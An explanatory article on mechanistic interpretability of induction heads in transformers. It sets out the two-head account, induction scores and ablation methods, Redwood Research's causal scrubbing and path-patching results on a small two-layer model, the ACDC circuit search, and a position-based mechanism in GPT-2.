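# Redundant and distributed induction circuits in transformers

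## The two-head account of induction

In the study of language models, induction is the completion of a repeated pattern. If a text contains the sequence [A][B] and [A] appears again later, a model that performs induction raises its predicted probability of [B]. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it works for a surname that never occurred in the training data and for strings of random symbols.

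The usual explanation of induction involves two attention heads, small components of the model that sit in different layers and work in sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), working at the AI company Anthropic, derived it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* from the weights of a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as more text precedes them. The explanation has since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Later experiments have cast doubt on the claim that two heads are responsible, and evaluating that evidence requires a version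 of the account precise enough to test.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each position it produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss on a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

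Each position has a vector, the residual stream, that the layers update in turn. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with one another. One position can therefore hold both "this token is X" and "the token before it was Y".

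Attention heads move information between positions. Each performs a matching step followed by a copying step. For matching, the head multiplies the stream at the current position *i* by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream at every position *j* up to and including *i* by another matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the matching score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

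$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

For copying, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value. It averages the values using the attention weights, passes the result through an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

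An attention head's queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its values and output matrix determine what information moves and in what form. These two parts use different weights, and much of the work on induction depends on studying them separately.

Softmax concentrates attention on the matching position only if its score is well above the others. Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions, one of which scores 8 while the other 99 score 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, the match receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 97% of the attention. With a score of 4, it would receive only 36%. The match's share also falls as the context gets longer. With 999 other positions instead of 99, a match scoring 8 receives 75%. If two earlier positions match equally well, each receives about half.

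### The circuit on "D|urs|ley"

A Redwood Research post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, illustrates the account with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The passage introduces Mr. Dursley and, some sentences later, breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The model's tokenizer splits the surname into three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley", so the correct next token is "ley".

The first of the two heads is a previous-token head in the first layer. At every position, it attends to the token just before. At the first "ley", it attends to "urs", transforms that token's embedding and adds the result to the residual stream at "ley". The stream at that position now contains the embedding of "ley" and, in other dimensions, a record that the preceding token was "urs".

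The second head, the induction head, is in the second layer. At the final "urs", where the text ends, it computes its query from the embedding of "urs". Its key matrix reads the dimensions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at each earlier position encodes the token before it. The key at the first "ley" therefore encodes "urs". This matches the query and produces a high score, so most of the attention goes to "ley". In the copying step, the head reads the embedding of "ley" and writes a vector that raises the logit of "ley".

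The circuit is general because the match does not depend on the identity of the attended token. The head attends to "ley" because the token before it matches the current token, and then copies whatever is there. Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token had not occurred before, their induction heads attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head's key must contain information about the previous token. In the first layer, a key can be built only from the token's own embedding and perhaps its position, so the key at "ley" would be the same whether or not the token before it was "urs". A previous-token head in the same layer cannot help, because heads in a layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output. One-layer models can copy in a cruder way. Their heads attend from the current token to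 earlier tokens that often follow it in ordinary text, and raise the probability of those tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a table of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A ... B C". Such a table helps little when the pairing of A and B is new.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, compared small one-layer and two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. They trained them on sequences of characters in which each trigger character was always followed by the same successor, chosen afresh for each sequence, so the model could only learn the successor from its first appearance. On later appearances, the two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. The one-layer model managed around 55%. This clearly shows that two heads can be enough,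 since the two-layer model had only two, but it does not show how a model with hundreds of heads does the same task.

Olsson and colleagues tested the depth requirement by altering the architecture so that each head could blend the previous position's key into the current one. In-context learning of the kind they associate with induction then appeared in one-layer models as well. So the first layer of the standard circuit seems to serve to get the previous token into the key, and a model that can do this another way doesn't need that layer.

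### Composition, and what the original authors claimed

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, the two heads compose. There are three ways for this to happen, according to which of the later head's inputs the earlier output enters:

- K-composition: the earlier output enters the keys, and changes which positions the later head can find.
- Q-composition: it enters the queries, and changes what the later head matches against.
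- V-composition: it enters the values, and changes what the later head copies.

The Dursley circuit is K-composition. Elhage and colleagues estimated composition directly from the weights. For K-composition between an earlier head *h₁* and a later head *h₂* they computed

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where W_QK combines a head's query and key matrices, W_OV combines its value and output matrices, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large when the later head reads from the dimensions that the earlier one writes to. They then subtracted the value expected of random matrices of the same shape.

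In the first published version of this measurement, the two-layer model from which the two-head account was derived looked almost as simple as the textbook diagram. The figure showed a single first-layer head K-composed with several second-layer heads, and no other significant composition. But a software bug, found after publication, had caused the code to compute a different quantity. In the corrected figure, the link to the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was somewhat messier than the account.

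Neither paper had presented the circuit as the only one. Elhage and colleagues called K-composition with a previous-token head "the minimal way to create an induction head", and remarked that other two-layer models develop a head that reaches further back, presumably so that the match can cover more than one token. Olsson and colleagues wrote of the "most basic form", and reported signs that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, also has a second mechanism that works through token positions. The simplification came mostly from later accounts. In the post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood complains that many people believe the mechanism in large models has been worked out, when the evidence for the two-head mechanism comes from toy models.

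### Four claims that could be false

The Redwood post makes the account testable by treating the induction head's keys, queries and values as separate inputs and stating where each is supposed to come from. With the number of copying heads added, the two-head account comes to four claims:

1. The induction head's keys come from one previous-token head.
2. Its queries come from the embedding of the current token.
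3. Its values come from the embedding of the attended token.
4. One head does the copying.

Claim 1 fails if several earlier heads feed the keys, or if the relevant head passes on more than the immediately preceding token. Claim 2 fails if the query also carries context, such as the token before the current one. Claim 3 fails if the induction head copies something that an earlier layer added to the attended position and that the embedding alone does not supply. Claim 4 fails if the prediction of "ley" depends on many heads that each add something to its logit.

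A model can satisfy some of these claims and violate others, so a single verdict on "the induction circuit" tends to be uninformative. Claim 4 also has less basis in the original work than the rest. Elhage and colleagues had several induction heads in their two-layer model and expected large models to form many. Their explanation of how an induction head works does not establish that one such head is enough to account for a model's behaviour, though readers can easily infer this from the diagram with two boxes.

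### Measuring induction

Weights are hard to read in large models, especially when other kinds of layer sit between the heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore switched from defining induction heads by mechanism to defining them by behaviour. They call a head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test hard because the model can't use its knowledge of which words usually go together. But a head can pass the test by any mechanism, so fifty heads that meet the behavioural definition are not necessarily fifty copies of the Dursley circuit.

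The most common measure is the induction score. The experimenter feeds the model a block of *N* tokens followed by the same block again. For every position in the second copy except the last, one records how much attention the head gives to the token that came after the earlier occurrence, and takes the average. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a formula for this average. If *t* counts through the positions of the block, leaving out the last, the formula amounts to

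$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

For example, if the block is A B C D, the second copy occupies positions 5 to 8. The formula averages the attention from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. A head that put weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these pairs would score 0.8.

Research groups compute this score under different conditions and use different thresholds to identify induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues used a block of 1,000 common tokens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 random tokens. It counted every head above 0.3 as an induction head, excluded every head below 0.1, and used the shape of the ranked scores to decide the cases in between. Attention is harder to concentrate over a longer context,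 so counts of induction heads from different papers may not be comparable.

The score also covers only the matching step. Olsson and colleagues list a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. It attended to the right place but had little direct effect on the prediction. In ordinary text this head helped with translation, and they guessed that later layers process its output further. A high induction score is a reason to examine a head, but it does not measure how much the model depends on that head.

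For the behaviour of the whole model the natural measure is the induction gain, the fall in average loss from the first copy of a random block to the second:

$$G = L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}$$

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that GPT-2's loss on repeated random tokens was 12.61 nats on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. The first-copy loss is worse than the roughly 10.8 nats expected from uniform guessing over a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, presumably because training on real text leads the model to make confident predictions that random tokens don't match. The second-copy loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 81% for the correct token. Disabling the five heads identified as induction heads barely changed the first-copy loss, which was then 12.51, but raised the second-copy loss to 7.65. This removed about 61% of the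 gain and left 4.86 nats, or 39%.

### Ablation, and three words that are easy to confuse

Ablation means disabling a component to see what depends on it, and the result can depend on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This also deletes any constant part of the output, which later layers may rely on for reasons unrelated to induction. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant part. Resampling ablation, which the Redwood post used, inserts the component's output on a different text. This keeps the output realistic but sometimes gives the model misleading information.

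Experimenters who ablate a head must also choose whether to let later attention patterns change. If they remove a previous-token head and let the patterns change, the induction heads above it will attend elsewhere, and the measured damage will include the disruption to those heads. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they record the attention weights from an intact run and hold them fixed while removing the head. This measures the effect of the head's output on what gets copied and predicted, excluding its effect on where later heads attend.

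One must also decide how many heads to remove. A knock-out test ablates one head and leaves the others active, which shows whether that head is necessary. A keep-one test ablates every comparable head except one, which shows what that head can do alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) ran both tests on the second layer of a small transformer. The two tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50,000 wrong tokens each have a logit of 0, and that each of four induction heads adds a fixed amount to the logit of the right token. The entries below are the resulting probabilities of the right token.

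| Each head adds | All four active | One knocked out | Only one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98.5% |

Induction is distributed in all three rows because several heads each supply part of the effect. It is redundant only in the lower two, where the model can lose a head with little harm because the others suffice. The middle row is the easiest to misinterpret. Its four heads together produce the whole effect, but a researcher who ran only knock-outs would conclude that each head hardly matters, and one who ran only the keep-one test would conclude that none of them can perform induction.

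A backup head is one whose contribution grows when another head is removed. In the table, no head changes its contribution, and the remaining contributions happen to be sufficient. Suppose instead that head A adds 15 to the right token's logit and head B adds 2, for a probability of 99.8%. If A is knocked out and B still adds 2, the probability falls to about 0.01%. If B adds 13 instead, the probability is still 90%. Both this model and the redundant ones survive a knock-out, so distinguishing them requires measuring the surviving heads' own contributions before and after, not just the overall loss.

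Even then, some of the apparent growth may be an artefact. Transformers rescale the residual stream before they compute logits, so removing one head's output can enlarge the effect of the other heads even though their outputs haven't changed. Olsson and colleagues gave this as a reason for caution about their own knock-outs, because the rescaling can hide the importance of each head when two do similar work.

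## What one small model's induction heads read

The first three claims of the two-head account each name a single source for one of the induction head's inputs. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested these claims on a two-layer, attention-only transformer. This should have been an easy test for the account, since the model is close to the kind it was derived from and some of its heads have the textbook attention patterns. When the researchers restricted all three inputs to their supposed sources, the induction heads kept only 35% of their benefit to the model.

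### Replacing whatever the hypothesis leaves out

The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It starts from a hypothesis about which information each part of the model depends on. If the hypothesis is correct, an experimenter can replace all other information with activations from an unrelated text, and the model should predict as well as before. For the induction heads, the test has four steps:

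1. Write the model as a graph of computations, with the induction heads' keys, queries and values as separate nodes.
2. For each node, mark the paths from the input text that the hypothesis counts as important.
3. Run the model on the text of interest, but feed a second, randomly chosen text into every unmarked path.
4. Compare the loss with that of the intact model, and with that of a baseline in which the induction heads receive only the second text.

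The separation in step 1 is needed because the residual stream at a position supplies the query, key and value, so changing the stream would alter all three. The experimenters therefore give each input its own copy of the first layer. For example, to test the claim about queries when the model predicts "ley" after "Mrs. Durs", they build the query from the embedding of "urs" plus what the first-layer heads would have written at that position in another text, such as a news article. The keys and values still come from the Harry Potter passage. If the loss stays the same, the query needed only the embedding.

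This is resampling ablation applied to single paths instead of whole heads. Redwood Research prefers it to substituting zeros or averages because an unmarked path may still be useful. The claim is only that the path carries no information about which token comes next in this particular text. The method also allows a milder replacement, in which the second text must match the first on some stated feature. One of the later tests on this model used this milder version.

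The result is a recovery score:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{hypothesis}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The score is 100% if the restricted model predicts as well as the intact one, and 0% if it predicts no better than a model whose induction heads read the wrong text altogether.

### The model and the chosen tokens

The model has two layers with eight heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 0 is the first layer, and "1.5" means head 5 of layer 1. Unusually, positional information enters only the queries and keys. Heads can use it to decide where to attend, but they never write it to the residual stream.

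The researchers identified the relevant heads from their attention patterns. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from "urs" back to an earlier "ley", as induction heads should. Head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes to the current token or the marker at the start of the text.

They evaluated the model on web text in passages of 300 tokens, but counted only predictions that follow certain tokens. To decide which, they compared two simple predictors. One knows only how often each token B follows A in general. The other also looks at the current passage. If A has already been followed by B *m* times and by something else *n* times, it assigns B the probability

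$$P_\beta(B \mid A) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(B \mid A)}{1 - P(B \mid A)} + \beta\,(m - n)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a probability, and β sets how much one earlier occurrence counts. With a β of 3, for example, a token that follows A only 1% of the time would get a probability of 17% after a single earlier AB. A token A went on the list if the second predictor had a lower average loss after it, by at least a small margin.

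This filter depends only on A, not on what actually comes next. The test set therefore includes passages where the earlier pattern does not repeat and induction gives the wrong answer. Redwood Research chose this design to study what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it carries it out.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. The loss rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received the second text. If the losses are in nats, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 85% to 81%. The rest of the model evidently predicts these tokens quite well without induction. The percentages below are shares of the 0.053 difference between the two losses.

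### The two-head account's score

The claim about values did best. With values built from the attended token's embedding alone, the model recovered 90% of the difference.

For the keys, the researchers tested a strict version of the claim, in which only head 0.0 could contribute, and only through what it copied from the previous position. Its attention weights came from the second text, so they did not depend on the first. This version recovered 79%.

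Queries built only from the current token's embedding recovered 51%. This is the least expected of the three results, because most explanations of induction focus on how the previous token gets into the key and treat the query as given.

With all three restrictions at once, recovery was 35%, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. The restricted model was closer to one with useless induction heads than to the intact model. The Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the outcome. Their guesses were roughly right, so at least some of them did not believe their two-head account was complete.

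Previous-token heads may still do what their name suggests, despite the shortfall in the keys. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported an earlier experiment on small two-layer models. He replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, and this recovered 99% of the loss difference. His experiment left all the other heads free to contribute to the keys, while the scrubbing test removed them. The two numbers probably use different baselines too, but together the results suggest that the previous-token head does attend to the previous token and that the induction heads' keys also use other information.

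### Why the joint figure is lower than any of its parts

Each separate test damages one input and leaves the other two intact. The joint test damages all three, and the damage compounds because the head has to find the right position before its copying can help.

An invented example shows this for queries and keys. Suppose the correct position has a matching score of 8 and 99 other positions each have a score of 0, so the correct position receives 97% of the attention. Damaging only the query reduces the score by a quarter, to 6, and the share of attention falls to 80%. Damaging only the key has the same effect. Damaging both reduces the score by a quarter twice, to 4.5, and the share falls to 48%.

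If the three shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points were additive, recovery would be 20%, but the observed recovery is 35%. A plausible reason is that damage to one input matters less once another is damaged. If the head has stopped attending to "ley", it makes little difference whether the value at "ley" is clean.

Multiplication fits much better, giving 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The same holds for the later hypotheses about this model, as the last two columns of the following table show. Each row describes how its hypothesis differs from the one above it.

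| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Adds average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Adds the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Runs four first-layer heads without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Treats three of them as attending to themselves, and restricts the keys again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
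| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

One would expect this close fit if errors in the three inputs acted roughly independently. The fit may also be partly luck, since it doesn't hold under a different measure of recovery on the same model, described below.

The introduction to the experiment gives 89% as the final result, but the main text ends with figures of 91% and 86%. The 89% is the figure for the last hypothesis in the table, which the researchers present only in an appendix.

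### The same token by another route

The first refinement starts from the fact that many first-layer heads give some attention to their own position. When a head does this, it reads the embedding of the current token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Let *x* be the embedding at a position, *M_h* the combined value and output matrix of head *h*, and *a_h* the average attention that the head gives to its own position. Ignoring the rescaling before each layer, the stream then contains

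$$x + \sum_h a_h M_h x$$

along with whatever the heads brought from elsewhere. Every term in this expression depends only on the current token. During training, the induction heads have presumably learned to read this whole mixture, since the embedding never reaches them without it.

The original test kept *x* and took the sum from another text. The query at "urs" therefore combined the embedding of "urs" with transformed versions of an unrelated token. This may well disrupt the matching step more than leaving the sum out would.

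The refined hypothesis lets all first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to the current position or, for keys, the previous one. Their attention weights still come from the second text, so the induction heads cannot use context-dependent changes in attention. Recovery rose from 51% to 76% for the queries, from 90% to 97% for the values, and from 35% to 62% for everything together.

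So about half of the shortfall in the queries came from information about the current token's identity, not about the context. The two-head account also says that the queries use the current token's identity, but here that information arrived partly through first-layer heads. On this reading, the claim about values is almost entirely right. The token that an induction head attends to determines nearly all of what the head copies, provided that one counts the first layer's fixed transformation of that token.

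### Matching more than one token

After this change, only the queries and keys needed further refinement. The second refinement let both depend on the current position and the two before it. This raised the queries to 87%, the keys to 91% and the total to 76%. The researchers tried other subsets of positions and found that three was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the improvement.

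One explanation is that the induction heads match on longer patterns. In the Dursley passage, both " D" and "urs" occur just before the first "ley", and both occur again at the end of the text. This is a case of XAB ... XA, in which X is " D", A is "urs" and B is "ley". The circuit needs two additions to use the second matching token:

1. At the first "ley", first-layer heads write a record of " D" as well as of "urs", so the key describes the two preceding tokens.
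2. At the final "urs", a first-layer head writes a record that " D" came before it, so the query describes the current token and its predecessor.
3. The dot product of query and key now has a contribution from A and another from X, and the score at "ley" is higher than it would be for "urs" alone.

The extra contribution matters most if the single-token match is weak or ambiguous. If the correct position has a score of 4 and 99 other positions have a score of 0, raising the 4 to 6 increases the correct position's share of attention from 36% to 80%. The match is ambiguous if the text contains both XAB and YAC before the final XA. A head that matches only A gives B and C the same score, say 8, and divides its attention between them. If the match on X adds 2 to the score at B, B receives about 88% of the attention and C about 12%.

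Scherlis found a similar effect in his models by a different method. He replaced the induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that made the head attend to the start of the text and to exact single-token matches. He reports in the paper by Olsson and colleagues that this recovered about 65% of the loss difference, and that adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. This is stronger evidence for longer matching than the scrubbing result, because the rule specified the longer match directly. The wider window in the scrubbing test could also help in other ways. For instance, the Redwood researchers suggest that the key might depend on the attended token itself, so that the heads perform induction only for certain values of B.

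### Heads that attend to copies of the same token

Three duplicate-token heads in the first layer caused a different problem. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, often attend almost entirely to occurrences of the current token. For example, from the last " Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to all the copies of that token.

One might expect these heads to tell the induction heads something about the history of the text. In the first layer they mostly can't, because the only thing a head can copy from a position there is the embedding of its token, and all copies of a token have the same embedding. If the head gives weights *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* to three copies of a token with embedding *x*, its output is

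$$a_1 M x + a_2 M x + a_3 M x = (a_1 + a_2 + a_3)\, M x$$

The result is the same as if the head had put all of that attention on the current position.

The earlier tests missed this because they used attention weights from another text. A token's copies are at different places in different texts, so on average the head's attention looks spread over the whole context, with only part of it on the current position. In a real passage, nearly all of it may go to the right token. Using weights from another text made the current token's contribution to the query too small and mixed in unrelated tokens.

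To check this, the researchers ran the three duplicate-token heads and the previous-token head on the real text with no restriction, for both queries and keys. Recovery rose to 98% for the queries, 97% for the keys, and 91% overall. But this hypothesis specifies very little about what those four heads do, since it would score just as well if they did something quite different from what their names suggest.

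The fourth refinement, which is more specific, splits the output of each duplicate-token head into the output it would have if it attended only to its own position, and a remainder. The first part comes from the real text and the remainder from the second text. The queries still recovered 97%, which is good evidence that the heads matter to the queries mainly as another way of representing the current token. They probably do other things too. Head 0.2 also attended from " GOP" to " Democratic" and " Party", and the researchers suspect a connection with "soft" induction, in which an earlier AB makes B more likely after tokens similar to A.

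Total recovery nevertheless fell from 91% to 86% because, for the keys, the researchers went back to the restricted version with 91%. That version assumes the previous-token head's attention does not depend on the text, but it sometimes does. In "I've", where the model's tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" it tends to attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends to the full stop itself more than usual.

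The hypothesis in the appendix accounts for some of these exceptions. It classifies positions as typical or atypical using a short list of rules about quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and substitutes the head's attention only from positions of the same type. This raised the figure for the keys to 94% and the total to 89%. The researchers call the classification somewhat wrong because it groups exceptions that have different effects.

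### A stricter measure on the same model

Loss recovery has a weakness that comes from averaging. A restricted model can do worse than the original on some predictions and better on others, and the two kinds of error cancel. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, reexamined the same induction heads with a measure that prevents this:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{hypothesis}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

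In one example, a newspaper article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A restricted model that is worse at induction has a lower loss on "Jazz". This failure to reproduce the original model improves the hypothesis's score under loss recovery but worsens it under the stricter measure.

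Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also evaluated every token in the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents, without the filter. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones, but the results followed much the same pattern. The two-head account explained 28.2%. Allowing the first-layer heads to contribute through the token at the relevant position raised this to 48.6%, and the largest gains were again in the queries (from 48.7% to 72.6%) and the values (from 64.1% to 86.2%). Adding longer matches brought the total to 55.2%. Three tokens was again the shortest window that performed well, but here the key covered the three tokens before the attended one. They think head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens, is a likely source of the extra context.

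The joint figures here are well above the products of the separate ones. For the two-head account, the product is about 17%, but the actual joint figure is 28.2%. The multiplicative pattern in the table above therefore does not hold in general for these heads.

To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual predictions. The restricted model tended to do worse on tokens such as "Newport" or "Bat" (from the surname Batiste) when they had already appeared in the article. The hypothesis already included every path that induction should need, so they looked for something else the heads might be doing. They propose that head 1.5 also follows a cruder rule, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever the current token is, and copies them.

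Parroting requires the key at a position to carry information about the token at that position. When they added the paths that supply this information to head 1.5, the proportion explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%. Separate tests on narrower sets of tokens pointed the same way. Their reported errors imply that the hypothesis without the parroting paths explained about 76% of the effect where induction was helpful, but only 46% where copying some earlier token was helpful. (These tests used different baselines, so the figures do not line up with the 55.2% for all tokens.)

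Some of the shortfall in scores on ordinary text therefore comes from a mistaken account of induction, and some comes from assuming that an induction head performs only induction. The first error counts against the two-head account, but the second does so only if we treat that account as a complete description of the heads.

### What an automated search kept

The hypotheses so far came from people who knew the textbook circuit and tried to repair it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) instead searched the same model with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with all 305 connections in the model's graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's activation with one from a corrupted text and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which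 is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently.

The search used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and considered only predictions of the second B in patterns of the form A, B, ..., A, B. At a threshold of 0.5623, it retained the previous-token head 0.0 and the induction heads 1.5 and 1.6, the same heads that the Redwood researchers had found by eye. It retained them whether activations were replaced with those from other texts or with zeros.

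This result appears to support the simple account, with a second induction head added, but it is also compatible with the scrubbing results because the two methods measure different things. The search keeps connections whose deletion does too much damage, and a high threshold removes those whose individual contributions are small. Causal scrubbing measures how much of the benefit a given set of connections restores. Head 0.0 can therefore be indispensable and still supply only part of what the keys contain. The choice of predictions also favours the simple circuit. In every case that Conmy and colleagues counted, B did follow A again, so the search did not test how the model avoids induction when it would be wrong.

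A search of this kind can also miss connections that duplicate each other. Suppose two first-layer heads both supply the query with the current token's identity, and either one is enough. Deleting the first has no effect, so the algorithm removes it. The second is then essential, so the algorithm keeps it. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three search methods they studied finds both inputs in such a case. They also report that their results on the induction task depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the heads. Duplicated information could cause this, but they do not establish that it did.

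### How much weight the percentages can bear

The 86% recovery score is a ratio of loss differences, not the share of the mechanism that researchers understand. The ratio can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and it depends on the choice of baseline and test set. Recovery was lower when the Redwood researchers evaluated the same hypotheses on all tokens instead of the filtered ones. In the comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, a co-author at Redwood Research later wrote that they were confused about how to interpret such numbers. A score of 95% would have made them sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores left open whether the explanations were good enough to be useful.

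A vague hypothesis can also easily get a high score. The claim that every path matters recovers 100% by construction, because it leaves nothing to replace. This is why the Redwood researchers did not stop at 91%. The 86% version specifies what the duplicate-token heads contribute, and I would put more weight on it as an explanation despite its lower score.

A good score also doesn't show that a hypothesis includes every part of the model that performs the same function. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any set that contains a majority predicts the outcome perfectly and the remaining voters look irrelevant. All these tests measure whether the chosen paths are sufficient. They also mostly treat heads 1.5 and 1.6 together, so they provide little evidence about the fourth claim, that a single head does the copying.

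The detailed percentages all come from one small model with an unusual treatment of positions. Scherlis's separate experiments give some support to the broad result that queries need more than the current token's embedding and that longer matches help. However, how this model divides the work among its components may not carry over to other models. For example, it relies on one clear previous-token head, while another small transformer has several.

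## Previous-token information without a previous-token head

The duplicate-token heads in Redwood Research's two-layer model could supply little beyond the identity of the current token, because that model doesn't add positional embeddings to the residual stream. GPT-2 does, so a head that attends to an earlier copy of a token could also retrieve the copy's position. An induction head could then use that position to find the token that followed the copy, without needing another head to record which token precedes each position.

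Olsson and colleagues call this a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. In programming, a pointer is the address of an item in memory, and adding one to it gives the address of the next item. The mechanism is simple and clearly workable, but there is much less published evidence that GPT-2 relies on it than there is for the standard circuit.

### Copying a position instead of a token

Suppose that A occurs at position 7, B at position 8, and A again at position 20, where the model should predict B. GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position, its position embedding, and adds it to the token embedding before the first layer. If e(A) is the embedding of A and p₇ is the embedding of position 7, the stream at position 7 starts as e(A) + p₇. The position-based route then has four steps:

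1. At position 20, a duplicate-token head forms its query from e(A). The key at position 7 also contains e(A), so the head attends there.
2. The head copies p₇ and writes it to the stream at position 20, in dimensions separate from those that hold position 20's own embedding.
3. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the copied p₇. Its weights shift the position by one, so that the query matches p₈.
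4. The key at position 8 contains p₈. The induction head attends there, copies e(B) and raises the logit of B.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the induction head's query. The standard circuit uses K-composition instead. The following comparison of the two draws on *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

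| | Standard route | Position-based route |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends | from 8 to 7, because 7 is one position back | from 20 to 7, because both hold A |
| Earlier head writes | the token A, at position 8 | the position 7, at position 20 |
| Induction head matches | A at position 20 with the A recorded at 8 | position 7, shifted by one, with position 8 |
| Type of composition | K-composition | Q-composition |

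Both routes need one match between identical tokens and one one-position shift, but they do these in opposite orders. The standard route does the shift as soon as the model reads B, whether or not A returns, while the position-based route does nothing until A returns.

Olsson and colleagues describe the shift as a rotation of the position embedding. If the embeddings lie around a circle, like the hours on a clock, one fixed rotation moves 7 to 8 and 11 to 12, so the head does not have to learn each pair of neighbours separately.

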